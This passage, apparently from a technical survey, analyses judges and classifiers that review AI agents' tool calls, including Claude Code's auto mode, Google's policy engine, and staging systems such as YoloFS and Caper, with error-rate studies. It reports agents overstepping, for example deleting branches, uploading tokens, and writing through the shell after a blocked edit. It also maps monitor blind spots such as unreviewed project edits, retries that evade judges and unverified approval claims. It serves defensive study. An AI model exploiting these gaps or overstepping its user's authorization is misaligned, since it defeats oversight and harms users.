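Google Cloud offers a judge for agents' tool calls as a product called Semantic governance policy. When an agent's model proposes a call, a gateway intercepts it and sends it to a policy engine. The engine also receives the user's current prompt, the chat history, the list of available tools, and constraints that an administrator has written in plain English. A language model then makes two checks:

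- whether the call matches what the user asked for
- whether it complies with the administrator's constraints

The call has to pass both checks. In Google's example of the first check, a user asks for a calendar summary but the agent's model proposes sending an email, so the engine rejects the call. For the second check, a constraint might forbid automatic refunds above $75. When the engine denies a call, it removes the call from the model's response and returns an explanation. The first check is on by default, but a customer can turn it off.

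For the pricing page, the proposed call contains the whole new page, and the prompt contains the instruction to leave the refund terms alone. The listed inputs don't include the file's current content. The engine could compare the two versions only if the agent had read the old page earlier and the chat history still contained it. Context compaction could remove the old refund line before the engine needed it.

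The engine also relies on written descriptions of the tools, and Google Cloud limits their length. A tool server's description can have up to 1,000 characters, a tool's 750, and a parameter's 300. The engine cuts off anything longer and logs a message, so an important warning at the end of a long description can be lost. These limits don't apply to the page that the agent writes, but an administrator would have about two or three sentences to explain which parts of the `content` parameter are off limits.

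Google advises administrators to write constraints with exact limits, such as a maximum of 72 hours for a test server or $50 for an account credit. Its examples of ineffective constraints include "Make sure not to create servers that are too expensive". This is sensible advice, but a duration and a credit amount are separate arguments of the call, so a deterministic rule can already check many of the constraints that suit Google's judge best. The check on the user's intent adds more, because nobody could list in advance every call that would be out of place in a request about a calendar.

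The judge also has to accept some statements without verifying them. One of Google's constraints forbids starting a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The user then writes that a vice president has approved a budget of $50,000, and the engine allows the call because the conversation documents an approval. The only evidence of that approval is the user's claim.

Google's overview and its guide to writing constraints don't include error rates. Customers can estimate their own with a dry run mode, in which the engine evaluates calls without blocking them.

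### How many alarms are right

A judge with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 writes violate a constraint. A judge with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 90 of the violations and 495 of the 9,900 acceptable writes, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are correct.

In general, if *v* is the share of writes that violate a constraint, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

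share of alarms that are right = vr / (vr + (1 − v)f)

When *v* is 1% and *r* is 90%, at least half of the alarms are right only if *f* is about 0.9% or lower. The next table applies the same formula to error rates from Feng and colleagues' tests, again with 10,000 writes and 100 violations.

| Model and the test that supplied its error rates | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
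|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B, AdaptiveSafety | 82 | 317 | 21% |
| AdaGuard-8B, DynaBench | 75 | 2,116 | 3% |
| GPT-5.2, AdaptiveSafety | 94 | 4,118 | 2% |
| GPT-5.2, DynaBench | 75 | 897 | 8% |

Ordinary writes would probably cause fewer false alarms, because both tests contain many deliberately difficult cases. The comparison still shows how much the false positive rate matters. In the first test, GPT-5.2 caught the most violations, but a reviewer would have to read about 45 of its alarms to find each real one.

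The assumption that 1% of writes are violations matters just as much. In the ANCHOR benchmark, the strongest agent produced working code but broke a constraint in at least 24.6% of tasks. If 25% of 10,000 writes were violations, the judge with 90% recall and 5% false positives would raise 2,250 correct alarms and 375 false ones, so 86% of its alarms would be right. The judge could therefore be very useful on long tasks with many constraints, even if its false alarms made it a nuisance on routine edits.

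Asking more questions adds false alarms. If a judge answers three questions about each page and has a 5% false positive rate on each, it will wrongly refuse about 14% of good pages, assuming its mistakes are independent. With ten questions, it would wrongly refuse about 40%. Narrow questions can make each answer more accurate, as SafePyramid suggests, but accuracy has to improve enough to make up for the extra questions.

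Judges also take time and money, so some systems use them only on part of the content. OpenAI runs smaller, faster classifiers first to choose what its slower reasoning model examines. The reasoning model therefore never examines violations that the classifiers miss. If each stage independently catches 90% of violations, together they catch only 81%. A faster judge avoids some of this tradeoff. In tests of agents at work, *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reduced the average review time per task from 4.80 seconds with a conventional language-model judge to 1.33 seconds, and observed no policy violations with either.

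### Should a model decide?

The main argument for using a model is that it can take meaning into account. *AgentTrust* (2026) observes that fixed rules respond to surface patterns, which works well when the danger always has the same form, such as a command that deletes an entire disk. But an engineer debugging a system and a thief may both run `kubectl get secret`, which retrieves stored credentials, and a rule that looks only at the command has to treat them alike.

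Critics object that a model may decide the same case differently on different occasions. In Parallax, the classifier caused all but four of the false blocks, and the judge caused those four. All four involved commands that followed the same path through both configurations, yet the judge blocked them in one run and not in the other. Fokou attributes this to random variation in the model. Jing and colleagues also found that the smaller Qwen model's decisions varied between repeated runs, even after they fixed the output format.

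Developers can reduce this variation and measure what remains. With the fixed format, Qwen3.5-27B stopped every forbidden operation in all three runs, although it also refused five or six of the 80 permitted ones each time. Adding a second judge is a less reliable remedy. On the formal access policies, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request. Requiring gpt-oss-safeguard to agree as well eliminated that mistake, but the second judge refused another 171 valid requests.

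Manipulation is a more serious objection, because a judge has to read text that an attacker may have written. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user tried to trick the model into saying "access granted" against its instructions. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted in 51.2% of cases and the model it was based on in 63.9%, so training a model to apply policies doesn't necessarily make it better at ignoring instructions from the wrong source. The test didn't measure classification, and OpenAI doesn't recommend the gpt-oss-safeguard models for chat, so the result doesn't show how often planted text would change a verdict.

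Parallax limits manipulation by giving its judge only the proposed action, without the conversation, the task or the agent's state. This leaves an attacker fewer places to put instructions for the judge. But the judge can't assess faithfulness without the user's request. For the pricing page, a better compromise would be to give the judge the user's original request and a saved copy of the old page, both stored where the agent can't change them. The new page would then be the only untrusted input. AdaGuard similarly puts the policy in the model's trusted instructions and the agent's record in a marked section that the model should treat only as evidence.

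A log of decisions doesn't show whether they were correct. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* gives the example of a classifier that assigns a real attack a risk score of 0.05. The policy correctly allows anything with such a low score, so the attack gets through, and the log contains a clear explanation for the wrong decision.

Supporters of judges can also point out that without a judge, a misleading footnote usually goes unchecked. A judge that misses 10% of such footnotes still catches the other 90%, which the code would let through. The critics' strongest answer is that this 90% may hold for an agent's honest mistakes but not for an attacker who can keep trying. If each new wording had an independent 10% chance of getting past the judge, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. An honest agent has no reason to search for wordings the judge will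 miss, so the judge protects much better against the agent's mistakes than against a deliberate attack.

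## A deployed permission classifier and the edits it does not read

Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before most commands and file changes. Auto mode hands most of those decisions to a language-model judge, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, dates auto mode's launch to 24 March. By November 2026, it was the default for new interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code.

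The prompts had become a weak check. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of them, and people who see many prompts stop paying close attention. Users could instead turn the prompts off. Anthropic's internal log recorded agents deleting remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and attempting changes to a production database. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager because the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. It tuned the classifier mainly to stop overeager actions and honest mistakes, though a block works the same way whatever caused the action.

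### Which actions the classifier reviews

Claude Code sorts tool calls into three tiers, and a model reviews only one of them.

| Tier | Examples | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools, and actions the user has already allowed by a rule | Reading a file, searching the code | Allowed without review |
| File changes inside the project | Editing `site/pricing.md` | Allowed without review |
| Everything else | Shell commands, web requests, outside services, changes to files elsewhere | The classifier decides |

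Some users have rules that allow any shell command or any Python program. Auto mode suspends rules this broad because they would let the riskiest commands run without being checked by the classifier.

The pricing page belongs to the project, so the agent can write "first payment" into the refund line without review by the classifier. Anthropic says it exempts such edits because each review adds a delay and routine coding involves many edits. People can also review the edits later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file and shows what changed.

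These are good reasons for ordinary source code, which developers often test and read before release. But version control only makes a review possible, and somebody still has to check the change against the user's request before customers see the page.

The exemption is itself a metadata check, and it allows every edit inside the project, so its false negative rate there is 100%. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, also leave file edits out of their approval system for shell commands, on the grounds that the call already contains the full change. This makes an edit easier to judge than many commands, but only if something checks its content.

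### What the classifier sees

For the actions it does review, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes all other text the agent has written, along with the results of the tool calls.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision. For example, the agent might write that the user had already approved a deletion, or that a branch was certainly its own. Removing tool results protects the classifier from prompt injection, and the classifier can often judge an action without them. If an instruction planted in a tool result leads the agent to send passwords to an unknown website, the request is suspicious even without the tool result.

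The drawback is that the classifier can't tell where the agent got a piece of information. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. The agent may have found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up, and the call looks the same to the classifier either way.

Anthropic also found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the input made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions, perhaps because the transcript was longer and contained the agent's own account of events. When given only the tool calls, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

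These choices would limit the classifier even if Anthropic extended it to project files. The old refund line reaches the agent as a tool result, which Claude Code removes from the classifier's input. If the agent overwrote the whole page, the classifier couldn't detect that "first" was new unless the user had quoted the old line. A smaller edit that includes both the old passage and its replacement would show the change.

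The agent still reads the tool results, so Anthropic runs a separate detector on them. If a result appears to contain an injection, the detector adds a warning before the agent reads that result.

### Two stages and their errors

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the fast filter, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few that don't.

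Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured false negatives on 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | False positives, 10,000 real calls | False negatives, 52 overeager actions | False negatives, 1,000 artificial attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
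| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only release actions that the filter flagged, so it reduces false positives but increases misses. On the real calls, it cut wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40. It also released roughly one in nine of the overeager actions that the filter had caught.

The 17% is imprecise because it comes from a sample of only 52, with about nine misses. The 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Most blocks could also be mistaken if overeager actions are rare. If one call in a thousand were overeager, there would be about five mistaken blocks for each correct one.

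A mistaken block usually does little harm, however, because the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach, and it can often continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Danger and consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger, such as a force-push that would overwrite a project's shared history, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed changes, hasn't mentioned force-pushing. Approving one action earlier in the session also doesn't mean approving every similar action later.

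Danger and consent are separate judgments because they depend on different evidence. The danger of a force-push is mostly visible in the command, but whether the user agreed to it depends on what they said and how much their words cover. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix these errors, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

In Anthropic's current configuration guide, the classifier's rules now combine the two judgments. Anthropic divides the rules into hard blocks, which no user instruction can override, and soft blocks, which a listed exception or the user's explicit consent can override. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't count as consent to a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Anthropic's documentation on permission modes adds that approval normally covers one action, and that "you can force-push" is too general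 because it doesn't name the branch.

Neither judgment shows that the agent's text is faithful. The changed refund line matches none of the default block rules, so nothing in those rules would make the classifier check whether the user consented to the change.

Auto mode lets the user set boundaries on what the agent does. If the user says "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block a push even where its default rules would allow one. The boundary remains until the user lifts it, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. "Leave the refund terms as they are" is a boundary of the same kind, but the edit that breaks it is inside the project and skips the classifier, so the boundary can't stop that edit.

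Boundaries also exist only in the conversation. Anthropic warns that the classifier can lose one if context compaction removes the message that stated it, which is the kind of loss Salle and colleagues measured. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that denies the action outright, but a rule denying edits to `site/pricing.md` would also block changes to the annual plan.

### A test with ambiguous requests

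In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode in April 2026 with their benchmark, AmPermBench. It has 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target, extent or risk often isn't, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The requests cover four kinds of maintenance: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. For each request, a fixed policy lists what the agent may change and what it must leave alone. The researchers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together in the test environments, for example by including a similar job that belongs to somebody else.

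The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model classified each action as within or outside the policy. A person independently labelled 50 of the actions, and 44 of those labels matched the model's.

| | Actions | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 160 | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
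| File edits inside the project, not reviewed | 93 | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All | 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The edits that skipped the classifier made up 36.8% of all actions, and more than half of them changed something the user hadn't authorized. The 100% follows from the design, but the test also provides evidence that this tier can contain a large share of the harmful changes, in this case 51 of 142. Ji and colleagues also point out that review through version control is less reassuring when project files hold the current state of a running system, because an edit may take effect before anybody reviews it.

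Of the actions that the classifier did read, it blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorized ones (30%) and 22 of the 69 authorized ones (32%). On these requests, a block gave almost no indication of whether the user had authorized the action. Part of the explanation may be that the agent retried some blocked commands and each attempt counted separately. Thirteen of the 22 mistaken blocks came from the tasks about restarting services.

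For requests involving high-impact environments, such as production, auto mode's overall false negative rate was 74.7%, compared with 88.1% for low-impact environments. The difference in its false positive rate was much larger, at 34.8% compared with 9.2%. These results fit Anthropic's own diagnosis and are what one would expect from a classifier that responds to danger but has trouble working out what the user authorized, though Ji and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory.

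The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely in auto mode and 38 with all permission checks turned off. With one run per task, a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Some of the gap between the two false negative rates exists because the 81.0% includes edits that the classifier never read. Without those edits the rate is 70.3%, still about four times Anthropic's 17%.

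Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the difficulty of the cases. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real work, where an agent may overstep by a wide margin. Ji and colleagues wrote their requests so that permitted and forbidden targets would be easy to confuse. If a classifier misses 5% of obvious oversteps and 70% of these close cases, it will miss about 17% of a test set in which 18% of the cases are close, and 70% of a set in which all of them are. The same classifier can therefore produce both results. The false positive rates differ for a similar reason, since most of the 10,000 everyday calls were probably far from the limits of what the user had authorized.

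The two tests also define a bad action differently. Ji and colleagues counted any change outside the policy as bad, including minor ones in a development environment. Anthropic's classifier checks mainly for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems, so some of the misses in AmPermBench are actions the classifier wasn't designed to stop.

Neither rate predicts how auto mode would perform for another team. A team whose users give exact instructions about ordinary code should expect results closer to Anthropic's. A team that asks an agent in vague terms to tidy up shared systems should give more weight to the figures from Ji and colleagues, although Anthropic has changed the classifier since their test.

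### How people did on the same commands

Anthropic defends auto mode partly by comparing it with the people it replaces. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study from August in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for coding sessions in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm.

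The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had stopped. The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence that people who face a long series of prompts approve dangerous commands. It may overstate how careless they are in their own work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous and no tester had asked for them, so the study included few cases where consent was in doubt, which caused most of the misses Anthropic had examined earlier.

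Data from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because a model graded the harm.

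The tester study covered commands, not whether a file's content was faithful to a request. People might even do better than auto mode at catching unfaithful edits. Manual mode asks the user before most edits, and even a tired user would catch some of these changes, while auto mode approves edits inside the project without review. Nobody in the study had to spot an altered refund line, so we don't know how many people would have caught it.

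Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Users may reject some plans because they have changed their minds about the task, rather than because they read the plan carefully. Still, a plan describes in plain language what the agent intends to do, so it gives the user a better chance to object than a long series of commands does.

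### What has changed since the launch

Anthropic has changed the classifier since March, according to its documentation as of November 2026. The classifier now also reads the project's CLAUDE.md file. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and gives the classifier the result. Claude Code also leaves read-only calls, such as file searches, out of the classifier's input. The default model is now Claude Sonnet 5, while the original system used Sonnet 4.6.

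More context appears to help the classifier catch attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and rules for handling data. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were designed to find its weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of its miss rate in ordinary work.

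When Claude Code sends a review request itself, it still removes tool results from the request. In many sessions, however, Anthropic's servers now do the review as part of the agent's normal requests to its model. The documentation describes the removal only for Claude Code's own review requests, so it may not apply to reviews on the server.

The classifier still doesn't review file edits inside the project, except edits to protected paths. A company could write "Never change the refund terms" in CLAUDE.md, and both the agent and the classifier would read it. The agent might follow the rule, but if it changed the terms on the pricing page, the classifier wouldn't review the edit.

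The argument from version control has become weaker in one respect. In March, Anthropic listed pushing directly to a project's main branch among the actions the classifier blocked, because this can bypass review. The current defaults allow the agent to push to any branch of the repository it is working in, including the main one, unless the branch's name marks it as being for publishing. If the software company's website updates automatically from the main branch, the altered refund line could reach customers before anyone has reviewed it.

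The classifier does check the push, mainly for dangers such as secrets or private data leaving the repository. Its input includes the agent's earlier edits, so it may contain both the new refund line and the user's instruction to leave the terms alone. The classifier might detect the conflict and block the push, but none of these tests measured how often it would. The repository's settings can still require a person to approve changes to the main branch. Users can also add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before it pushes, which gives them a chance to compare the page with their request before the page goes online.

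## Writes whose effect cannot be read from the call

An opaque write is one whose resulting content or effect a check can't read from the call it receives. When an agent runs `make site`, for example, a build script produces the page, and the call contains only the command. If the agent calls `write_file("site/pricing.md", content)` instead, a check can read the new page in the call. Claude Code's auto mode lets edits inside a project through without review, but the call for such an edit still contains the change.

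### Three causes

Often the call doesn't show what the write will change. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent runs `make clean && make`, and the project's Makefile determines what `clean` deletes, which is only the `build/` folder in one project but the source code and the repository's history in another. A check that receives only the command can't distinguish the two projects, just as a check on metadata can't distinguish the $30 page from the $36 page.

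Sometimes the content is in the call, but not in a readable form. An Excel workbook is a compressed archive of smaller files, so a call that writes one contains a long string of encoded bytes. Searching that string for "Northwind Air" would normally find nothing, even if the name filled a whole column. This cause is the easiest to remove, because a check that has a program for the format can unpack the file unless it is encrypted.

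A check may also read every word and still be unable to determine the effect, because the effect depends on what later runs or reads the text. Suppose the software company's billing program has the setting `refund_days: 30`. The program, not the settings file, determines whether the 30 days run from each payment or only from the first. Code and an agent's own notes raise the same problem. A bad line in the `MEMORY.md` file from the study by Chen and colleagues has no effect until an agent reads it during a later task.

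*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 77 reports, shell commands bypassed the rules on the agent's built-in file tools. In 52, a filter checked a command's text but not its effect, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script does. People mostly report failures, so these counts don't show how often such commands cause harm.

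Even a command that appears only to read may run another program. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which concerns the software that carries out an agent's tool calls (the harness), mentions a cluster-management tool whose configuration can name a program that runs on every read. The paper also explains that the harness can't use the same interpretation of a command for both approval and refusal, because approving a command without asking requires interpreting it exactly as the shell will, while refusing one requires catching anything that might be dangerous.

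### From the command to the spreadsheet

Suppose the user also asks, "Add the annual plan to the revenue forecast, and leave the monthly prices as they are." The agent adds the plan to `plans.csv` and runs `python build_report.py`, an existing script that reads that file and writes `forecast.xlsx`. The information available to a check changes as the command runs.

| Moment | What a check can find out | What remains unknown |
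|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes the call | The command, the folder and the user's request | Which files will change, since the call doesn't even name the spreadsheet |
| The check opens the script | The code and the file names in it | The figures, which depend on `plans.csv` and on the libraries the script loads |
| The script runs | Which files it opens, which bytes it writes and which servers it contacts | What the compressed bytes mean |
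| The script ends | The exit code and the finished file, which a program can unpack | Whether the figures are the ones the user wanted |
| Someone opens the spreadsheet | The figures on the screen | Whether they will stay the same, if formulas fetch outside data |

An exit code of 0 normally means only that the script ended without reporting an error. The script could have changed the Team plan's price to $36 and still returned 0.

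Some harnesses don't record which files a command changed. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces one harness's shell tool description, which says this and suggests that the agent run `git status` afterwards. But Git misses files outside the repository and any that the user has told it to ignore, as Zhong and colleagues point out. In *Before the First Edit?*, Varun (2026) used a more direct method, hashing every Python file in a test repository before and after each action. This detects changes to those files whether the agent used an editor, a copy command or a script.

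Reading the script and working out what it will do is the earliest way to prevent a bad forecast without running anything. This often works for short scripts, but it has a mathematical limit.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved the following theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Let φₚ be the function that a program *p* computes. This function may be partial, meaning that *p* runs forever on some inputs. Let *C* be any set of computable partial functions that contains some but not all of them. Then no algorithm can always finish and correctly answer, for every program *p*, whether φₚ belongs to *C*.

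This applies to files if we treat the files at the start as the program's input and the files at the end as its output. The condition "Given today's files, the program finishes and leaves the Team price at $30" then defines such a set. Some programs meet the condition and others don't, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets the condition.

The proof shows that an algorithm for *C* would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program *M* ever stops on a given input *w*. Assume that the function that never returns anything is outside *C*. (If it is inside, use the same argument for the functions outside *C*, since deciding one question decides the other.) Choose a program *q* whose function is in *C*, and build this program:

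```
t(x):
    run M on w and ignore the result
    return q(x)
```

If *M* stops on *w*, then *t* computes the same function as *q*, which is in *C*. If *M* never stops, *t* never returns anything, so its function is outside *C*. An algorithm that could classify *t* would therefore reveal whether *M* stops on *w*. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do this for every *M* and *w*. If one existed, somebody could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of the result.

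Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies limits of this kind to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by agents. For a rule such as "never perform this action", running a program long enough reveals any violation, but no procedure can clear every safe program. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved.

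A time limit makes the question decidable, since a gatekeeper can run the program until the limit and observe what it does. Pérez-Acle proves, under standard assumptions about how efficiently one program can run another, that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in every case. A program can run the checker on itself and do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the verdict is wrong if it arrives early enough for the program to act on it before the limit.

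These results leave considerable room for useful checks. An approximate analysis may return "don't know", or make mistakes only in the direction of caution. It could refuse any script that might write to a file other than `forecast.xlsx`, though it would also refuse some harmless ones. A company could also restrict the language, for example by letting agents describe changes only as a list of cells and new values. Programs in such a language can't run forever or do anything besides change the listed cells, so a check can determine everything they do.

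A programmer can also supply a proof that a particular program behaves correctly. Checking a proof is mechanical, though finding one may be very hard. No sound method of this kind can prove every safe program safe, but a company needs proofs only for the programs it uses. Pérez-Acle also reports that, in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle was atypical and came from programs designed to cause it.

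The last option is to run the program once and look at what it did. This avoids most of the difficulty for the forecast, because the user needs this one spreadsheet to be right, not a guarantee about every spreadsheet the script could produce. The difficulty returns when the agent delivers a program that other people will run later.

### Running the command on staged files

To inspect a run before its changes become permanent, the system has to keep those changes apart from the real files. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS to do this. They named it after the "YOLO mode" in which some users let an agent run without approval prompts.

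YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the ordinary file system. When `build_report.py` opens `forecast.xlsx` for writing, YoloFS copies the workbook into a separate store and lets the script change the copy. For each changed path, a map points to the copy in that store, to the file's old location if the agent has only renamed it, or to nothing if the agent has deleted it. The script works in what looks like an ordinary folder with its changes in place, while the original files stay as they were.

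After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. At the end, the user sees the combined changes and decides whether to commit them to the real files, which the agent can't do itself.

YoloFS records snapshots as markers in a log of changes, so the map it uses to serve current files doesn't grow with each snapshot. If the agent changes a staged file again after a snapshot, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. To restore a snapshot, YoloFS replays the log entries that led to that state.

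Undoing a write doesn't help if a script has already read a password and sent it somewhere, so YoloFS also has access rules for each path. If the rule is "ask", the command pauses while the user decides whether it may read or write that file.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also damaged files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 10 tasks and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks. In one of those 8, a command meant to check code style had deleted two source files.

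In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage, although the user could still reject the staged changes. One script copied a project to a staging folder and then deleted the originals, which the agent treated as normal for a deployment. Another replaced the project's settings with production defaults. The agent read the new settings and found them "safe and expected". It had accurate information about what had changed but misjudged whether the user wanted the change.

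YoloFS added little delay. The time to read and write a large staged file was within 2% of normal. In a longer test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it.

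### Who should judge the observed changes?

YoloFS relies first on the agent to notice its own mistakes. Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, gives that job to a separate judge. Caper runs each shell command in an isolated container with the network turned off and records what the command does. The judge receives the user's task, the conversation, the command and a short report of its effects, including line-by-line changes to small text files. If the judge approves, Caper keeps the result of that run. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

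To test this, the researchers extended Zhong and colleagues' hidden-damage tasks. They wrote 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also deletes a protected file or replaces its content with a stub such as `// removed`. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a check that looks only at the request and command can't tell the two apart.

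The protected file ended up damaged in 71.6% of the tasks when the agent ran without approval, 62.7% with Claude Code's auto mode, 35.3% with YoloFS and 7.8% with Caper. The comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS, because Wu and colleagues judged the staged files before the user's final review, one of YoloFS's main protections, and reproduced only the parts of YoloFS that the agent sees. Still, the result shows the danger of relying on the agent to undo damage, which remained in 33 of the 36 runs in which the agent undid nothing.

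The researchers also varied what Caper's judge received in addition to the conversation.

| Additional information for the judge | Tasks that ended in damage | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects, without the changed text | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Observed effects, with the changed text | 7.8% | 1.0% |

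A judge that had to guess what commands would do blocked most of the harmless ones. Running the commands removed nearly all of those false alarms. Including the changed text in the report mattered only when a tool had overwritten a file. Of the 51 overwriting tasks, 3 ended in damage when the report included that text, compared with 10 when it showed only that the file's size had changed. The report showed deletions either way.

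These results are much weaker evidence about faithfulness than about obvious damage. When the judge saw only the command and its observed effects, without the user's request, 1.0% of the tasks ended in damage and it blocked none of the twins. The judge didn't need the request to recognize this kind of harm, such as source code replaced by `// removed`, because few users would want it. A script that moved the refund deadline would be much harder to judge without the request.

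Unreadable formats are still a problem after the run. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, the command `make migrate` deleted three tables from a database. The report showed only that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough for the judge to suspect data loss. A command that changed a price inside the database might leave the file's size unchanged. A check on `forecast.xlsx` would also have to extract the old and new cells before a judge could compare them.

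On SABER, a larger benchmark of development tasks that are easy to carry out harmfully, Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% without approval to 6.7%, but it also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed safely from 57.4% to 48.6%. Speed was less of a problem, as the judge took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide and the container added about half a second to each command it allowed.

Staging also works only for effects that the system can hold back. If a command updates a remote billing service, restoring local files doesn't reverse the update. Caper therefore blocks network access, but then a command that needs a real answer from that service can't finish. Even on one machine, a running program may keep information in memory that no longer matches the restored files. *DeltaBox* (2026) deals with this by saving and restoring files and program memory together.

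### Replacing the shell with narrower tools

A developer can make the effect of many writes readable from the call by giving the agent more specific tools. With a tool such as `set_cell(sheet, cell, value)`, the call would show an attempt to put $36 in the Team plan's cell, and a simple rule could refuse it. Rules like Sapien's can restrict a tool's arguments, so more specific arguments allow more precise rules.

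Models will often use such a tool without being forced to. Sarfati's *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written* describes experiments at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. In 300 coding sessions, the model had both a shell and a tool that replaces one exact piece of text with another, and it used the editing tool for 561 of the 579 calls that changed existing files. Similarly, Varun observed 15 runs in which an agent using a smaller model changed Python code, and the first change in each run went through a structured editor.

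When Sarfati removed the editing tool, the model had to make every change through the shell. It made 496 of 546 changes, or 91%, with Python scripts or one-line Python programs. Giving an agent only a shell, which some people recommend for simplicity, therefore makes its writes much harder to check.

However, an agent that has a narrow tool may still be able to write through the shell. In some of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a rule blocked a write through the built-in tool and the agent wrote to the same file through the shell. To enforce the narrow tool's limits, the developer has to remove the shell or deny it access to the protected files. Removing the shell is reasonable for an agent that only maintains a pricing page, but a coding agent needs it to run tests and builds.

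Narrow tools also don't make every argument simple. A `description` argument is free text, and if a tool accepts code, a check can read the code but still has to determine what it will do.

### Detecting an overwrite before the command exists

Goodfire's main experiment tested whether a model's activations reveal that it is about to change an existing file. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it produces text. Sarfati trained a probe, a simple statistical model that turns one such list into a score, to predict whether the next shell command would overwrite something.

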